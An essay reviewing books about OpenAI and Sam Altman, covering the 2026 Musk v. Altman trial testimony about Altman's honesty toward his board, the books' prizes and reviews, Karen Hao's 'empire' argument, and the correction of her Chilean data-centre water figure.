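Musk's case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. On 6 May the jury watched a video of Murati's deposition, in which she testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had excused GPT-4 Turbo from safety review. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Altman’s words*, reports that Murati checked with Kwon, found that his account differed from Altman's, and sent the model through the committee to be safe. According to Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, she answered "not always" when asked whether Altman had been honest with her by the autumn of 2023.

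She did not present herself as a safety campaigner. Her criticism was "completely management related", and in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* her complaint is about "Sam creating chaos". (Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) has her saying this of Musk, which is probably a slip, since the other reports have Altman.)

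Murati's part in the crisis looks stranger in the exhibits than in Hagey's excerpt. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a list of complaints that Murati wrote in September 2022 and apparently gave to Altman. It mentions "constant panic" and a habit of doing everything at once. While Altman was trying to get his job back, he and Murati exchanged 78 text messages in 14 hours. In one, she told him that the directors had explained all their reasons to her. In Hagey's excerpt, the board withholds those reasons from Murati when it asks her to take over, but she had heard them by that Monday morning at the latest. She was also the first to sign the staff letter.

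Toner's explanation was that Murati had wanted the board to make the decision look legitimate, without seeing that her own support would have done that. Toner said Murati kept checking the direction of the wind and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati's own explanation was that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Both could be true, since Murati could have thought Altman unfit and still wanted him back if the alternative was the company's collapse.

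Toner said there was "no one single cause" for the firing. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report that she described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever, who appeared in person, confirmed his memo and said he had later supported Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed. He called the attempt to remove Altman a "Hail Mary".

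### Altman's answer and the law firm's review

Altman testified on 12 May. He blamed "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026). He called the firing an "incredible betrayal". Musk's lawyer told Altman that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he lied to or misled them. Altman replied that he wasn't aware of what they had said but didn't agree, The Mendocino Voice reports.

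A misunderstanding could well explain the three enhancements, since a busy chief executive might misstate what a committee had approved. It is a less convincing explanation for the opinion attributed to McCauley, which she never held.

OpenAI's main defence predates the trial. After Altman's return, two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw a review by the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024 the company announced that the lawyers had attributed the firing to a loss of trust between Altman and the old board, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. The lawyers thought that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. They also found that the board had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever's deposition later supported that last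 criticism.

However, OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot see how the lawyers reached their findings. Farrow and Marantz found that this shocked some current and former employees. Altman told the two reporters he believed every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing on the results. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors said doubts about the review might require another investigation. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, said under oath that he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence but was too far removed to judge the investigation itself.

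### The verdict

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took about two hours to find against Musk. They decided he had missed the three-year deadline to sue, so they never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission, as Fortune (2026) explains. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, Michigan Public (2026) reports. The jurors also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped in any wrongdoing, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

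The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether Altman lied to his board in 2023, because nobody asked the jury to decide that. Musk's claims were about a charity and its money, and the firing was presented as evidence of Altman's character.

### Why agreement between the books proves less than it seems

Hagey and Hao worked separately and mostly agree, and sworn witnesses later told much the same story. These accounts are not three independent confirmations, because only a handful of people knew what had happened inside the board, and the books, the magazine and the lawyers all depended on them. Most of the GPT-4 Turbo story, for example, traces back to Murati. She took a screenshot and talked to Kwon, Sutskever put her material into his memo, the directors read the memo, Hagey wrote about the incident, and Murati then repeated it in her deposition.

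An excerpt from Hagey's book was also an exhibit at Sutskever's deposition, where lawyers for both sides asked him about it. Witnesses who testified in 2026 had a year beforehand to read a polished account of events they only partly remembered.

Sutskever's testimony is a better test, because he said he was unfamiliar with the article and hadn't spoken to Hagey for it. OpenAI's lawyer read him two passages from it. He agreed that he had been waiting for a moment when the board's make-up would allow Altman's removal, and said he had been considering it for at least a year. He denied having expected the employees to cheer, and said he had thought they wouldn't feel strongly either way. Hagey's sources were right about his plan but somewhat wrong about how he expected employees to react.

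Testimony under oath adds to the books' accounts because witnesses face penalties for lying and opposing lawyers can ask difficult questions. Within a few minutes of questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever admitted that he hadn't checked several of his claims, which no reader of the books could have known. The messages and memos add more than the testimony because they date from before there was a lawsuit or a book to influence.

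The evidence now stands roughly as follows.

- Documents or several participants establish that Sutskever accused Altman in writing of habitual lying, that Murati had complained about his management a year before the firing, and that four directors signed his dismissal. The texts also show Murati helping Altman's return within days.
- Murati is the main source for what Kwon said about GPT-4 Turbo, and the only source Sutskever had for the Y Combinator claim. Sutskever is the only person known to have heard Altman misquote McCauley, and he alone has testified that Toner was the keenest on a merger with Anthropic.
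- Altman disputes that he meant to deceive anyone, and insiders dispute whether the law firm's review was thorough.
- People also disagree about how far safety was the reason. Murati says her complaints were about management, and OpenAI says product safety played no part. But the enhancements, the India test and GPT-4 Turbo all concerned safety review, and Sutskever thought Altman's conduct made a safe AGI less likely. The likeliest reading is that the directors weren't reacting to a dangerous model. They had stopped believing what Altman told them, including about whether anyone had checked the models.

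## Reviews, prizes and a factual correction

Olson and Hao both won major prizes, and reviewers who read Hagey's and Hao's books together mostly believed the books' reporting on Altman. But prize juries and reviewers rarely check a book's figures. In late 2025 a blogger found that one figure in *Empire of AI* was wrong by a factor of a thousand.

### Prizes and sales

*Supremacy* won the Financial Times and Schroders Business Book of the Year Award on 9 December 2024, and Olson received £30,000. According to The Bookseller (2024), the judges look for the "most compelling and enjoyable insight into modern business issues". Roula Khalaf, who edits the Financial Times and chaired the jury, praised Olson for presenting the development of AI as "a thrilling race", though Olson would have liked to call the book *Governance*.

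The 2025 award went to Stephen Witt, rather than Hagey or Hao, for *The Thinking Machine*, about Nvidia and its chief executive Jensen Huang, according to the sponsor, Schroders (2025). Sebastian Mallaby won on 2 December 2026 with *The Infinity Machine*, according to Talking Biz News' *Mallaby becomes first two-time winner of FT Business Book of the Year*. His was the third AI book in a row to win, and Khalaf's remarks each time focused on the entrepreneurs. For example, she called Huang "single-minded" (quoted in Shelf Awareness' *Awards*, 2025). A prize for insight into business will tend to favour books about people who run businesses.

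Hao's main prizes came from critics and librarians. The National Book Critics Circle (2026) gave *Empire of AI* its nonfiction award on 26 March 2026. The judges were rewarding her argument as well as her reporting. Christoph Irmscher, who chaired the committee, called the book "a gripping tale in which there are no heroes, not even tragic ones", and said Hao had shown convincingly how altruistic ideas became a quest for dominance that relied on exploited labour.

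Hao also won the New York Public Library's Helen Bernstein award, according to her website. The prize goes to working journalists whose books draw attention to important current events or social problems. An 11-person library committee chose the finalists from more than 100 submissions, according to Texas State Library's *2026 NYPL’s Helen Bernstein Book Award for Excellence in Journalism Finalists* (2026).

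There is less evidence on sales. The publisher of Hao's book describes it as a New York Times bestseller and one of the paper's Notable Books. Mallaby's book was also a New York Times bestseller, according to Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby Wins the Financial Times Business Book of the Year* (2026). Bestseller lists rank books against other books sold that week, so they don't show how many copies a book sold.

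Altman responded publicly by naming the books OpenAI had helped with, which did not include Hao's. The day before her book was published, Mashable ran an interview with Hao under a headline about why Altman "tried to discredit her book". His list is not evidence about whether the other books are accurate.

### Reviews of Hagey, Hao and Rivlin

Transformer concludes from both books that Altman habitually deceives and manipulates people, and that we may all come to regret that he still runs OpenAI. The Economist is more restrained, judging from the two books together that Hao's concerns about him are valid. It says that a chief executive who doesn't seem fully trustworthy is a problem anywhere, but particularly at a company like OpenAI.

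Both reviewers were struck by how early the complaints began. Altman was still supposed to be running Y Combinator when he helped to found OpenAI. Jessica Livingston, one of Y Combinator's founders, was hurt when she learned how much time he was giving to the new lab, and The Economist says that she fired him. He had also used Y Combinator equity to help recruit for OpenAI. Sutskever's memo relied only on Murati's word for why Altman left, so Hagey's account gives that claim some support. Another Y Combinator partner defended Altman to Hagey as a moral man but conceded that "sometimes he moves so quickly that he breaks trust".

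The reviewers differ more about which book is better. Transformer prefers Hagey's *The Optimist* because it is tighter and connects Altman's youth to his later conduct. It calls Hao's reporting "exemplary" but thinks her polemics get in the way. The Economist calls both books excellent and doesn't choose between them, though it finds that OpenAI's refusal to cooperate made Hao's account sharper. Tim Wu evidently also liked both, since the publicity for each quotes the same words from his New York Times review, "excellent and deeply reported".

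In The New Yorker, Benjamin Wallace-Wells called Hao's reporting inside OpenAI exceptional. She also persuaded him that the public should worry less about whether AI is sentient and more about labour and the environment. Transformer's reviewer took nearly the opposite view. The two disagreed about whether Hao's larger argument improves or spoils her book, not about the facts.

Poole was harsher on Rivlin's *AI Valley*, which he thought read like a soap opera for startups. He found it too kind to Reid Hoffman and also objected to its structure, because Rivlin built the book around Inflection, which failed in the market, while more important work happened elsewhere. Demis Hassabis, whom Poole calls a real genius of the field, is mostly absent, and Rivlin calls him "snide" for doubting Mustafa Suleyman's technical skills. The book also has little about Meta's or Musk's models. Reporters who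 follow one company closely from the start run this risk, since they can't know in advance which one will win.

### Are AI companies empires?

Hao argues that AI companies resemble colonial empires in four ways: they take other people's resources, depend on cheap labour, claim to be bringing progress to everyone, and use the threat of worse rivals to justify going faster.

The first part of the comparison starts with data. Deck recounts that OpenAI collected as much of the internet as it could and left the copyright lawsuits for later. It did so because of scaling laws, which describe how a model predictably improves with increases in its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. A company that relies on these laws always wants more of all three. More computing power requires more data centres, which need land, electricity and often water. Hao followed that demand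 to Chile and Uruguay. Daniel Pena, a researcher in Montevideo, told her that companies come to poorer countries for cheap water, untaxed land and badly paid workers.

Her reporting on labour is the strongest part of the argument. The contract worker she met in Kenya, Mophat Okinyi, worked for Sama, which OpenAI hired in 2021. He read and labelled sexual text, much of it about the abuse of children, so that OpenAI could build a filter to block such material. He had to label 15,000 pieces a month for less than $13 a day, or under two cents apiece if he worked 22 days a month. He became depressed, and his wife left him.

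The refugee in Colombia, Oskarina Fuentes, is a well-educated Venezuelan who gets her work through a platform called Appen. She has to wait for tasks to appear, sometimes in the middle of the night. Ftrain's *AI's Hot, Hot Mess*, a mixed review of the book, calls the chapters on these workers very special and wishes there were ten times as much of them. Fuentes didn't dislike the work itself, but she wanted a full-time contract, a steady salary, health care and a manager she could talk to. Hao admits that this problem is easier to solve than the work itself would be, and ordinary employment law could do much to solve it.

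Hao compares OpenAI's promise to build AI that "benefits all of humanity" to past empires' claims that they were civilising the people they ruled, and asks, "a better future for whom?" Science News' *Does the AI industry operate like a modern colonial empire?* reports that OpenAI also presented itself as a more responsible steward of AI than Google or Chinese companies. Hao thinks the heads of the rival firms are in the same struggle for power, so the competition gives all of them an excuse to rush.

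The Economist thinks the comparison "goes too far". Hao likens the AI boom to the cotton gin, a machine that made American cotton far more profitable and so, in her words, "only served to intensify slavery". Transformer grants that AI companies exploit people, but objects most to the comparison with slavery and colonialism, which it finds distasteful and worries trivialises both.

Transformer also disputes the economic history behind Hao's argument. Hao draws on *Power and Progress*, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, to argue that technological revolutions tend to make life worse for people without power. Transformer replies that technology has, over time, raised life expectancy and cut child mortality in every part of society. That is a good reply to a claim about technology in general, but "over time" can mean several generations, which is too long to help Okinyi. Acemoglu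 recommends Hao's book on her website.

Hao's own cases suggest another difficulty. When the Uruguayan government refused to reveal how much water a planned Google data centre would use, Pena sued and won. In Chile, a court ordered a reassessment of the effects of another Google project, and Google halted it. People under colonial rule could seldom stop a project by going to court. The companies Hao describes are rich and influential, but unlike colonial empires, they need permits from governments that can refuse them. Ftrain adds that Hao leaves out the users. Hundreds of millions of people chose to use these products, and some of them pay to do so.

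Her defenders read the comparison more loosely, as an account of who bears the burdens of AI and who profits. Deck thinks it works best where Hao ties it to particular people and places, and notes that scholars had been writing about "data colonialism" since 2019. He concedes that Silicon Valley companies behaved like this long before OpenAI, and that Hao spends little time on them. Science News stresses that Hao isn't against AI as such. She admires a small project in New Zealand that uses it to help revive the Māori language, and she wants fair wages, tighter regulation and smaller models built for particular tasks. Science News calls these remedies "a little rudimentary".

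On this reading, the argument holds up fairly well for labour and for the companies' sense of mission. It is harder to judge for water, because it depends on how much water the companies would take, and Hao got her most striking figure wrong.

### The water error

Google planned to build a data centre in Cerrillos, a municipality on the edge of Santiago. Local activists read its 347-page environmental filing and found that the data centre could draw 169 litres of drinking water a second. Hao wrote that this was more than a thousand times what the roughly 88,000 residents used.

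In November 2025 Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, pointed out that this could not be right. Andy Masley runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, D.C., and calls himself "just some guy" with an interest in how the media cover the subject. Hao is a severe critic of effective altruism, but that has no bearing on the arithmetic, which anyone can check:

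- A year has 31,536,000 seconds, so 169 litres a second comes to 5,329,584,000 litres a year.
- Hao's endnote put the residents' use in 2019 at 5,097,946 litres. Dividing the first number by the second gives 1,045.
- But 5,097,946 litres shared among 88,000 people for a year is about 0.16 litres each per day, less than a small glass of water. People need to drink two litres or more.

Hao's document came from the local water authority, which had labelled cubic metres as litres. A cubic metre is 1,000 litres, so the residents used about 5.1 billion litres, or 159 litres each per day. That is close to the 180 litres Masley gives as the Chilean average. The data centre could therefore use 1.045 times as much water as the residents, not 1,045 times.

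In a reply to Masley, Hao said the figure had seemed strange to her, and that a Chilean journalist working with her had asked the water authority whether it had confused its units. The authority never answered. She and the journalist then asked other Chilean journalists and organisations who had followed the story, and they confirmed the number. Their agreement was a weak check if they all got the figure from the same document, as they may well have done, and dividing it by the population would have been a better one.

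On 17 December 2025 Hao (2025) published a correction, thanked Masley and took full responsibility. In the new sentence, she writes that the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos". Masley praised her directness the next day.

She also corrected a paragraph about AI's global water use. The first edition said that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027, straight after a sentence about drinking water. Researchers at the University of California, Riverside, had given that figure as an estimate of withdrawal, which is all the water that data centres and the power stations supplying them take from rivers and other sources. Power stations return most of it. Only about a tenth would evaporate, which is what the researchers meant by consumption, and Masley calculates that about 3 per cent would be drinking water. Hao changed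 "consume" to "use" and explained that much of the water goes to generating electricity. "Use" is accurate, but readers could still miss that most of the water is returned.

### What Hao and Masley still dispute

The 169 litres a second was the most Google would have been allowed to take. Masley argues that companies apply for enough water to cover the hottest day with every machine running, and normally use much less. Google had permission to draw about the same amount for its data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, and used roughly a fifth of it. He guesses from this that the Cerrillos site would have needed about a million gallons a day. He also prefers to compare that amount with the use of the whole water system, which serves about 650,000 people, instead of with that of Cerrillos alone.

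| Comparison | Data centre, litres a year | Local use, litres a year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao, first edition | 5.33 billion | 5.1 million (Cerrillos residents) | 1,045 times as much |
| Hao, corrected | 5.33 billion | 5.1 billion (Cerrillos residents) | 1.045 times as much |
| Permitted maximum, whole system | 5.33 billion | 54.1 billion | About 10 per cent |
| Masley's estimate, Cerrillos only | About 1.4 billion | 5.1 billion (Cerrillos residents) | About 27 per cent |
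| Masley's estimate, whole system | About 1.4 billion | 54.1 billion | Under 3 per cent |

(Masley's post gives 1.77 billion litres a year for his estimate, but a million gallons a day comes to about 1.4 billion. He made a slip too, though a much smaller one.)

Hao keeps the maximum because researchers don't agree on how far to discount such figures, so any discount would be a guess. Companies can also ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Aragon, Spain, where it wanted 48 per cent more for three existing data centres. These are fair points, and Masley's estimate does rely heavily on a single site in Oregon. But the first edition said Google "planned to use" the 169 litres, which sounds like a forecast. Google has since dropped the project, so neither figure can be checked against actual use. The simplest solution would be to call the 169 litres a maximum and mention what a similar site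 used.

The corrected figure is still large. Molly Taft writes in WIRED that a request for more water for a single facility than all of a town's residents use is "nothing to sneeze at", especially in a country that has had nearly 15 years of drought. Fengqi You, an energy systems researcher at Cornell, told her that data centres' water use is not a national crisis in the United States but could be a big problem in places already short of water. Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy and water use of computing, thinks that people often exaggerate the environmental effects of computers, but said that nobody can dismiss the water question without looking at the particular site.

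Hao's other water figures don't contain the same mistake, though how large they seem also depends on what she compares them with. She reports that Microsoft's data centres in Iowa used 11.5 million gallons in one month while OpenAI was training GPT-4 there, or 6 per cent of the district's water. Masley replies that this would irrigate about 14 acres of corn. Both can be right, but the percentage matters more to the local water company and the corn comparison to someone wondering whether AI is using up Iowa's water.

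In Uruguay, Google planned to use two million gallons of drinking water a day. Hao compares this with the amount 55,000 people use, but it is only about 1.5 per cent of what Montevideo's system supplies. Hao also objects that the government tried to keep the number secret, which would be a scandal whichever comparison is used.

The error weakens Hao's picture of data centres as plunder, because the Cerrillos comparison was the most dramatic evidence for it. It doesn't affect what she reports about Okinyi's pay or her account of OpenAI, which comes from other sources and which Hagey's reporting and later testimony largely support. But it is a reason to double-check any figure of hers that rests on a single document. By the time Masley wrote, the book had been out for six months and had nearly 1,000 reviews on Amazon, and he believed he was the first to notice the error. Hao had also repeated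 the thousandfold claim in an interview with Tech Policy Press, and a correction in later printings won't reach everyone who heard it there.
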